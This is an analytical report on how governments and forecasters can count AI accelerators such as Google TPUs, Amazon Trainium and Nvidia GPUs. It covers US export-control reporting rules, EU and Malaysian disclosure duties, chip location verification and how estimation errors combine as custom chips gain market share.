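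A hypothetical Google fleet of 10,000 TPU v7 chips in Singapore would have 369 million TPP, or about 23,000 H100e. Google would need a licence once companies covered by the rule could use 326 of the chips, about 3% of the fleet. Those 326 chips would draw about half a megawatt, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the ratio of computing power to electricity at Google's 2026 building in Omaha. The smallest sites in the Federation of American Scientists' satellite study are about a hundred times larger. Customer records can therefore reveal much smaller amounts of this kind of use than satellite images can.

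However, the threshold is based on what certain customers can use, not on what the data centre contains. If no such customer rents from Google, its fleet could grow to a million chips without triggering this part of the rule.

### When Google ships TPUs to itself

A Google TPU shipped from TSMC's factories in Taiwan to Singapore is subject to US law, because BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology or software. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS kept the worldwide scope of this claim when it rescinded other parts of the earlier rules. The chip remains subject to US rules after another company builds it into a foreign-made server. Because the rules apply to shipments, a company can need a licence, or have to file a report, even when it sends a chip to its own data centre.

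The table shows what BIS learns when a US hyperscaler sends a custom chip to its own foreign data centre.

| Duty | Covers the custom chip? | What BIS receives | Chips in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for sites that serve Chinese and similar companies | Yes, above 12 million TPP | Licence applications | Not covered |
| Licence or monthly reports for five countries | Yes | Model, TPP, quantity and destination | Not covered |
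| Foundry and packager limits | Rarely, since BIS has approved the main designers | Reports on newer designers | Few, if any |
| Cap on sales to China | Only if the company sells the same chip to China | US volumes of that chip | Covered for those chips |

The monthly reports are the most useful of these for counting chips. Amazon's cloud division has data-centre regions in all five countries, so BIS should learn of every Trainium chip that Amazon sends there from now on. The reports would list Trainium chips and Nvidia's GPUs in the same format, with the same measure of speed, so the regulator would lose almost no information if companies in those countries shifted from GPUs to custom chips.

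Even so, adding up the reports wouldn't give a reliable total. They begin in late 2026, so they leave out chips already installed. A TPU that went to Thailand for assembly and on to Singapore might appear in two reports. Officials can compare the seller's and buyer's records for a merchant GPU, but when Google ships chips to itself, it holds both sets of records. The customer checks have the same weakness, since Google as the supplier would be judging its own screening as the operator.

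Google would not need a licence or file a monthly report if it sent the same TPUs to its data centre in Finland, as long as the restricted companies stayed below the threshold. It would still have to keep export records for five years and show them to BIS on request. An official could use those records to investigate a particular shipment, but nobody at BIS would routinely add up the shipments.

Other destinations fall between these two cases. A&O Shearman lists licence requirements for the United Arab Emirates and for countries in two other groups, which include much of the Middle East. Companies tell BIS the quantities they plan to ship when they apply for a licence, but they may ship less than the licence allows.

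### Foundries and packagers

TSMC is the only company that knows how many TPUs, Trainiums and Nvidia GPUs leave its factories. A reporting requirement for foundries could therefore cover nearly every leading accelerator, including those bound for the United States. The existing US requirement is much narrower because it is meant to stop Chinese designers from getting chips made abroad under another name. In late 2024, TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a die it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei accelerator.

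BIS responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which made foundries and packaging companies presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, whatever the customer calls them. A later BIS notice (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involve a designer that BIS has approved, an approved packaging company, or an "authorised" designer that meets set criteria.

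Foundries must report to BIS on their work for authorised designers, which are mostly newer customers that BIS has not yet approved by name. The first list of approved designers included Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Broadcom and MediaTek. The reports therefore leave out almost all the custom chips that outsiders find hard to count. BIS exempts approved designers because it trusts them, whether or not anyone knows how many chips they order.

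The November rule tightens the system for designers in China, other countries that face licence requirements and the five newly listed countries. For these designers, some of the attestations about a finished chip's characteristics that foundries could previously use are no longer enough to overcome the presumption. Shipping controlled chips from a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised now requires a licence, whatever the destination.

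The law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that only designers in Taiwan and certain groups of allied countries can be "authorised". Israeli designers therefore face disruption unless BIS has already approved them. These companies will have to tell BIS more about themselves, but they account for a small part of the world's accelerators.

The duty is also limited to foundries that comply with US rules, so it gives BIS no count of the accelerators that SMIC makes for Huawei. For those chips, officials have to rely on intelligence or on the same kinds of estimates as everyone else.

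### Chips at home

BIS also learns little from export rules about the United States, where the hyperscalers have built most of their largest sites. When Google brings TPUs from Taiwan to Nebraska, the shipment is an import, so none of the November duties applies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer mentions that the president has recently raised the idea of restricting US companies' data centres abroad. If such a policy moved chips from Malaysia to Texas, BIS's monthly reports would no longer cover them.

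A January 2026 rule on sales to China gives BIS partial data on US chip sales (Federal Register, 2026). It limits a company's shipments of a licensed chip to China and Macau to 50% of the number it has shipped to customers for use in the United States. A seller that wants to send 100,000 chips to China must show that it has shipped at least 200,000 for use in the United States. The rule produces a US figure for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but not for the TPU or Trainium unless Google or Amazon decides to sell them in China.

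The United States came much closer to a general count under President Biden. His executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report any large computing cluster that they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to clusters in one data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of more than 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. The order didn't specify the number format. Assuming 8-bit operations,

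10²⁰ ÷ (4,614 × 10¹²) ≈ 21,700 TPU v7 chips,

which is equivalent to about 50,500 H100e or 800 million TPP. That is 67 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, but the two numbers measure different things. The 2023 threshold applied to everything in the cluster, regardless of who used it or made the chips.

By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's first building in Omaha holds about 40,000 H100e and would have fallen just below the threshold. The third building, with 111,000, would have exceeded it if Google had linked the chips into one cluster, as would Amazon's campus at New Carlisle. Under the duty, officials would therefore have learned the computing power of the largest TPU and Trainium sites without needing to know prices, margins or chip power draw. The duty would not have covered the smaller buildings where Amazon keeps many of its Trainium chips.

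In September 2024 BIS proposed a regulation that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finalised the regulation when President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025. The reporting requirement was based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require information from industry and that remains available.

A related rule, the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. It was still a proposal in March 2025. Officials would have learned more from it about who was using chips than about how many there were.

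The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 and never enforced, might also have produced company-wide totals. It would have given large US cloud companies a single authorisation for data centres in many countries if they kept at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. To check that condition, BIS would have needed each company's totals at home and abroad, including custom chips. The November 2026 rule formally removes this authorisation.

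### Malaysia and the European Union

Other governments have begun to ask about the chips within their borders. Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If the final text doesn't define "GPU", operators could argue that it excludes TPUs and Trainium, which could leave a large gap in the reporting. A definition based on TPP would prevent this because it would apply to any maker's chip.

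The power figures would at least show that something was missing. Suppose a site reports 100 megawatts of IT power and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.09 kilowatts per GPU, the GPUs account for about 63 megawatts. The remaining 37 megawatts could be powering ordinary servers or as much as 29,000 H100e of Trainium, at the ratio Epoch AI estimates for New Carlisle. Officials would know which sites to ask about, but the public would not if Malaysia kept the reports private.

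Malaysia doesn't have this information yet. Its investment and trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament in early December that "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked Washington for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's chips, so that customs officers can check whether the equipment later leaves the country. That list wouldn't cover a hyperscaler's imports of its own accelerators. BIS's monthly reports will include those accelerators if a US company receives them, but BIS would have to agree to share the data with Malaysia.

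The European Union requires companies to report on electricity use and on model training. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power must report their energy use and other operating data to a European database, which publishes only aggregated figures. A site with a few hundred TPU v7 chips is large enough to meet that threshold. The same rules apply whichever company made the chips, but the reports don't separate accelerators from other servers.

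The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record how much computation and time they used for training, and to give these records to the European Commission's AI Office on request. A developer must also notify the Commission when a model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. From these records, an official could estimate how many chips a training run needed. If a model took 10²⁶ operations over 90 days and the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed, the cluster needed a peak speed of about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. Reaching that speed would take about 19,000 TPU v7 chips at their 16-bit rate, which is half their 8-bit rate. The method works for custom chips and for chips outside Europe. But the 30% is an assumption, and the result covers only one training run, so it leaves out any chips the developer uses to serve customers, which may be many more.

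### Chips that report their own location

An export report shows where a chip was supposed to go, but not where it is now. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of the US Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have location verification before export. It would also require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place.

One method uses the speed of light to work out how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. Slow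 networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has copied its key.

Nvidia opposes mandatory controls inside its chips. In 2025, just after Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected security risks in its H20 chip, it argued that "kill switches" and backdoors would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Supporters can reply that a timed, signed message doesn't require the ability to shut a chip down or read its data. That reply addresses the security objection better than the commercial one, since Chinese buyers may distrust any chip that American law requires to identify itself.

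Location reporting would add little to counts of custom chips as long as the designer keeps them. Nvidia can lose track of a GPU after two or three resales, which smugglers have exploited, but Google knows where its own TPUs are. Officials lack that information because no rule requires Google to report it. Location reporting will become more useful when Google and Amazon sell chips to outsiders, because a TPU in a customer's data centre can be moved as easily as a GPU. The bill would apply to exports, so it wouldn't locate chips in the United States.

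### Objections to the November rule

Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has any authority to regulate renting out computing capacity. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing this capacity "would not be subject to" its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new powers from Congress.

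BIS replies that the rule is a logical extension of existing controls, and that it regulates what happens to the hardware. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, had already stated that companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they are located, have needed a licence since November 2023. The November rule goes further. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that the 2023 requirement has always applied to shipments for a data centre where such a company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power.

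National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that this makes years of apparently legal rentals illegal in hindsight, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments "contestable". The claim could still produce information, because BIS tells companies that broke the requirement to come forward voluntarily, and any that do will reveal rentals officials may not have known about.

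A successful lawsuit would probably do more damage to the limits on renting than to the counts. The monthly reports depend on the licence requirement for shipments to five countries, which is a conventional export control. A court could find that BIS can't regulate cloud services and still leave that requirement in place.

Companies also complain that they can't tell when they have reached the threshold. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to different restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 200 TPU v7 chips, each has access to 7.4 million TPP, which is below the limit, but their combined 14.8 million is above it. The rule also doesn't define "significant volume" for existing data centres, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to expect that this includes anything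 over 12 million TPP. BIS could fix both problems after the comment period closes, but the deadline for existing data centres falls less than a month later.

In Singapore the objection is about cost and delay. *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, describes shipments stalling while companies work out which documents they need. Buyers have to disclose who will eventually use the chips, which they may not know. Nvidia and other suppliers have reportedly paused or reduced shipments to the country, though Singapore's government notes that the reports are unconfirmed. But the article argues that companies that learn to comply early will become trusted traders.

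That argument is more persuasive for a large cloud company than for a small reseller. A hyperscaler that ships its own chips to its own data centres already records their model, quantity and destination, so the monthly report should take little work. A report on the chips in its domestic data centres, which no US rule currently requires, should also take little work.

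## Whether a larger custom share makes the totals less certain

Since no government publishes a count of custom chips, forecasters will have to keep estimating them. The argument that their totals will get worse has four steps:

1. Nvidia's figures are the best check on any count of accelerators.
2. Custom chips have no equivalent.
3. Other sources don't fill the gap.
4. The world total therefore becomes less certain as the custom share rises.

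A larger custom share probably does make the totals less certain, but the effect on the world total is modest and depends more on which companies gain share than on whether their chips are custom.

### How good a check Nvidia provides

Huang gave shipment totals once, in round numbers, and they stop at October 2025. A sceptic could say that counts of Nvidia's chips since then are as unverified as counts of Google's.

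Still, one comparison gives some idea of how far off the method can be. If a Blackwell GPU counts as 2.53 H100e, the units Epoch AI modelled come to about 10.7 million H100e and Huang's totals to 11.6 million. The model was about 7% low for the two generations together, a smaller error than its 15% on Blackwell units alone.

Nvidia's customers provide another check. CoreWeave, the cloud company, had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. It therefore added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts in 2024:

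290,000,000 W ÷ 197,000 ≈ 1,472 W per GPU.

Nearly all the new chips were H100s or H200s. Epoch AI estimates 1,454 watts for each of these from server specifications, the method it uses for data-centre sites, so the two figures agree to within about 1%. For 2025, when CoreWeave published its power capacity but not its GPU count, Epoch AI estimated the number of GPUs from the power and Nvidia's sales mix. At typical rents, that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion, and CoreWeave reported revenue of $5.1 billion. The revenue comparison is weaker evidence than the power comparison, because Epoch AI had to assume the rents and how much of the time customers used the chips.

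Google hasn't published a TPU count, so nobody can run the same test on its fleet. Nvidia's figures are patchy but are the best available.

### Whether custom chips are the problem

Outsiders know less about AMD's accelerator sales than about Google's TPU purchases, even though AMD sells on the open market. AMD reports accelerators and server processors in a single data-centre line, and Epoch AI could narrow AMD's accelerator revenue for the third quarter of 2025 only to $1.7–2.4 billion. The top of that range is 1.4 times the bottom, before any uncertainty about chip prices. The equivalent step for TPUs is estimating the share of Broadcom's revenue that comes from XPUs, which gives a ratio of only about 1.1.

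Some custom chips may also become more like merchant chips. According to Asianet Newsable's *More Pain For NVDA?*, Ming-Chi Kuo estimates that Anthropic will want roughly 14 million TPUs in 2028 and 2029, and OpenAI 12 million. He forecasts shipments of 30–33 million TPUs in those two years, so the two companies would take at least three-quarters of them. OpenAI intends to own its chips, while Anthropic would buy some and lease others. Companies can cut the orders Kuo is estimating, but buyers on that scale would have to explain the spending to investors, as Meta did with Broadcom.

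Spending alone isn't enough to determine how much computing power a buyer received. In January 2026 Epoch AI changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google had bought and how much profit Broadcom made on them. Its estimates of Google's spending and the number of TPUs rose by 3% and 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%, mainly because it now assumed Google had switched to faster models sooner.

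By April, Epoch AI estimated that Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100e, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. If that figure came from the revised model, the old assumptions would have given about 2.9 million, below the interval. Epoch AI revised the model on experts' advice, and Google has published nothing that shows which version is more accurate. For Nvidia, executives' remarks about each generation's share of sales limit how much a similar revision could change the estimate.

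AMD's chips and most custom chips are hard to count because there are no regular figures for them by model.

### What other sources add

Supply-chain research can be faster than company accounts. SemiAnalysis says it told clients in early August 2025 that TPU orders for 2026 had increased greatly, and told them in early September that Anthropic wanted at least 1 million TPUs. Anthropic and Google confirmed the deal in October. SemiAnalysis sells this research and was describing its own success, but its dates suggest a lead of one to two months. However, the orders were for the following year, and customers can cancel orders or receive them late.

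Packaging capacity can limit how many chips a count has missed. Epoch AI estimates a near-zero probability that the four designers it tracks needed more packaging than existed in 2025. They used about 87% of the estimated capacity, so their output would have been 15% higher if they had received every remaining wafer and made the same mix of chips. With the lowest and highest capacity estimates, the increase would have been 7% and 23%, respectively. This limit is useful, but it relies on Epoch AI's figures for wafers per chip and can't be used to detect an overcount, such as the January 2026 estimate for Trainium2.

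By contrast, Epoch AI regards the large Trainium data-centre campuses as a robust floor for Amazon's total, since Amazon must have at least as many chips as it is running there. The accuracy of that floor depends on how well analysts interpret the cooling equipment. The two campuses in the February model held between about 0.8 and 1.0 million chips when Amazon had 1.4 million, and the gap between floor and ceiling was too wide for the estimate to replace Amazon's own number.

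### Combining the errors

A total can be more accurate than the estimates that go into it, because an overcount of one maker's chips may offset an undercount of another's. If the errors are independent, the relative error of the total is

√[(s₁ × e₁)² + (s₂ × e₂)² + …],

where s is each maker's share of the total and e is the relative error in its count. In the table below, an "error" is half the width of a 90% interval, as a percentage of the estimate. All the errors and shares are assumptions.

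| Maker | Assumed error | Share, Nvidia-led | Share × error | Share, custom-led | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 35% | 3.5 |
| Google (TPU) | 15% | 25% | 3.8 | 35% | 5.3 |
| Amazon | 40% | 10% | 4.0 | 15% | 6.0 |
| Everyone else | 50% | 5% | 2.5 | 15% | 7.5 |
| **Total, independent errors** | | | **8.5%** | | **11.5%** |
| **Total, all errors the same way** | | | **16%** | | **22%** |

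The total becomes about a third less certain. Nvidia contributes less to the error because its share is smaller, and "everyone else" becomes the largest source of error. In the custom-led case, that group has 15% of the computing power but accounts for 43% of the variance (the sum of the squared terms).

The assumption for Nvidia is reasonable, since the one available check found a 7% error in H100e. The 15% assumed for Google is slightly optimistic, because the published interval extends about 18% either side of its midpoint and the January revision was twice that size. For Amazon, the interval in Epoch AI's February model runs from 32% below its central estimate to 42% above. That supports assuming 40% for a year in which Amazon publishes nothing, although the earlier estimate had missed by about 80%.

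The 50% for everyone else is the least well supported. Epoch AI lists estimates of Huawei's 2025 Ascend chip output ranging from 200,000, by the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, by SemiAnalysis. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely in China. Epoch AI's own interval for that year, 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, is much narrower than the range of its sources' estimates.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

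| Change | Nvidia-led | Custom-led |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5% | 11.5% |
| Google's error is 20% | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Google's error is 30% | 10.7% | 14.7% |
| Amazon's error is 10% | 7.6% | 9.9% |
| Each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 | 13.0% | 17.7% |

In every row, the error in the custom-led total is 2 to 5 percentage points larger. But much of the increase comes from share going to Amazon and the smaller makers. If all 25 points that Nvidia loses went to Google, the error would be only 9.5%. The first 10 of those points would raise it only from 8.5% to 8.6%, because splitting the total between two makers whose totals are fairly well known lets their errors offset each other.

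The mix of chips in the stock will also change more slowly than the mix in sales. DIGITIMES's forecast of 33.1% for Nvidia in 2027 is a share of the units shipped that year. If Nvidia starts with 60% of the stock, the stock grows to 2.5 times its size each year, and Nvidia supplies 35% of all new computing power, its share of the stock would be 45% after one year and 39% after two. The custom-led case therefore describes 2028 or later, even if Nvidia's share of new computing power falls as low as its forecast share of units.

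For a forecaster of the world total, the loss of accuracy is small compared with the speed of growth. When compute grows 2.5 times a year, an error of 8.5% equals about five weeks of growth, 11.5% equals about six weeks, and 22% equals less than three months. An error in one company's total matters more. At the same growth rate, the 1.8-fold overestimate of Trainium2 equals seven to eight months of growth.

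The unit used for the total also matters. On the index of capacity for AI agents, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* puts the TPU v7 at about 14% of the world total in mid-2026, far behind Blackwell. A total on that index therefore depends much more on the count of Nvidia chips, though converting chips into capacity adds its own errors.

### Errors that run together

The lower figures in both tables rest on the assumption that errors in the estimates for different makers are independent, which is doubtful because the same few analysts supply inputs for several makers. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis for Hopper and Blackwell prices, for the timing of Trainium deliveries, and for the number of Huawei's newest chips. If SemiAnalysis tended to overestimate production volumes, the counts for Amazon and Huawei could both be too high.

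An error in the assumed price of memory would affect the counts of both Nvidia's and Google's chips. Suppose high-bandwidth memory costs $5 per gigabyte more than Epoch AI assumes, and both sellers pass the increase on at their usual margins. The extra 100 gigabytes in a B300 would add $2,000 to its price, or about 5%. The 192 gigabytes in a TPU v7 would add $2,400, or 20%. An estimator using the old prices would count too many of both chips, with a larger error for the custom chip. Memory became much more expensive in 2026, so the current year's counts may contain this error.

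Some shared errors offset each other in the total instead. If an estimator credits Google with XPUs that Broadcom made for Meta, Google's count is too high and Meta's too low, but the total barely changes if the chips have similar prices per H100e. The same is true when an analyst divides a fixed number of packaging wafers incorrectly among customers.

Leaving a chip out always lowers the total. Epoch AI thinks that chips from the designers it doesn't track, including Meta, Microsoft and Intel, probably make up less than 10% of the world's computing power. If they made up 8%, the published total would be 8% too low before any other error, almost as much as the combined error in the Nvidia-led case. The formula doesn't include this error because it covers only uncertainty about the chips that were counted.

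A steady bias distorts growth rates less than it distorts totals. If a method always counts 20% too few custom chips, the error cancels out when an estimator divides one year's total by the previous year's, as long as the custom share stays the same. But suppose the share rises from 40% to 65% while the true total grows 2.6 times. The method then counts 92% of the computing power in the first year and 87% in the second, so its estimate of growth is about 2.5 times, a small error for a forecaster who cares mainly about the trend.

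Repetition can also make a single estimate look like several. The Federal Reserve (2026) charted the computing power of AI clusters by country, citing Epoch AI and its own staff's calculations. Finding the same pattern in Epoch AI's data would therefore not be independent confirmation. The Federal Reserve warns that its Chinese figures are lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

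### What a single statement can correct

The best reason to expect the totals to stay usable is that so few companies make these chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable and quantifiable, suppliers can deny it to particular users, and its supply chain is extremely concentrated. Their proposals included an international registry of AI chips.

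The shift to custom chips leaves much of that concentration in place. 聯合新聞網 reports that DIGITIMES expects more than 8 million TPUs and more than 3 million Amazon chips to ship in 2027. With Nvidia's third of the market, Google, Amazon and Nvidia would account for about 75% of all accelerators, which would make the total far easier to count than in a market with 50 designers.

A disclosure from one company can clear up a lot. Amazon's sentence about Trainium2 led Epoch AI to cut 1.1 million chips from its estimate. If Google and Amazon each published a total accurate to within 5%, the error in the custom-led case would fall from 11.5% to 8.5%, the same as in the Nvidia-led case. With totals accurate to within 10%, it would fall to 9.1%. If the other assumptions hold, two statements a year could therefore remove most or all of the uncertainty that the shift to custom chips adds to the world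 total.

Cambricon, a smaller company, reported selling 117,436 units across all its products in its annual report for 2025. Epoch AI subtracted about 7,200 cheap chips for devices outside data centres, leaving about 110,000 accelerators. Because Cambricon reported units, Epoch AI didn't need an estimated selling price for the accelerators or a supplier's profit margin.

One good reply to the argument from concentration is that an unclear statement can mislead as many people as a clear one can help. Huang's count could have misled people this way because it was of dies rather than packages. A total for TPUs that didn't name the model would also be unclear, because a million TPUs could be 0.93 million H100e if they were all v6e or 2.3 million if they were all v7. To be clear, a statement has to give the model, the date, and whether the chips are delivered or running.

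Another reply is that concentrated production doesn't require anyone to disclose it. TSMC could correct the counts for almost every designer at once, but it doesn't publish what it makes for each customer.

Chip manufacturing is also becoming slightly less concentrated, as SMIC makes chips that don't pass through TSMC and packaging work moves to Intel and others. Heim and Pilz's later objection to satellite images is less of a problem for the argument, because it applies to detecting chips from outside and not to asking the few companies that already have the information.

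### Choosing a replacement for Nvidia's figures

The table compares the main sources on the five tests of visibility. The width column gives the upper end of the range divided by the lower end, unless noted otherwise.

| Source | Width | Bias | Delay | Attribution | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's revenue | 1.3–1.4 for a quarter | Blackwell units were 15% low | Weeks after the quarter | Type of buyer, not place | Huang's totals, once |
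| Broadcom's revenue | 1.5 for all TPUs | Misses MediaTek's TPUs | Weeks after the quarter | Good until Google or Broadcom sells to others | None from Google |
| Companies' unit totals | About 1.2 for Trainium2 | Companies choose what to publish | Irregular | Owner, rarely the site | Sites, roughly |
| Packaging capacity | A ceiling 7–23% above the 2025 count | Misses Chinese production | Irregular | Designer only | Other analysts' wafer counts |
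| Data-centre sites | 2.6 for a world total | Misses small sites | Weeks to months | Site, often the user | Oracle's figures for Abilene |
| Electricity statistics | 3.5 for AI in the United States | Includes other computing | Months or more | Country or state | Separate from chip sales |
| BIS's monthly reports | Close to exact per shipment | Misses US sites and most countries | About a month | Model, owner and destination | None when a company ships to itself |

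Forecasters would do best to combine Broadcom's revenue, companies' unit totals and packaging capacity. Broadcom reports revenue every quarter, and *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* uses it to estimate that shipments rose about 65% in units and doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Whenever Google published a unit total by model, forecasters could use it to correct the estimated level, and packaging capacity would limit how much the estimate could have missed. They will also need to include MediaTek's revenue as the v8t ships. Data-centre sites help with questions about a single developer but do little to improve estimates of the world total.

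Regulators need to know where chips are and who uses them, and Nvidia's figures have never shown this well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia's chips into China in 2024 and 2025, a range about as wide as the interval for all the TPUs in the world. Customs records show roughly where all makers' chips are, but not who uses them. Epoch AI used these records to estimate that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States.

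For regulators, the best replacement for outside estimates is a report from each designer on the model, number and location of its chips, checked against TSMC's count of the chips it packaged for that designer. Reports like BIS's monthly ones already have nearly the right format, but they would also have to cover data centres in the United States. TSMC's count matters most for custom chips, because TSMC is one of the few outsiders that know how many TPUs Google ships to itself.
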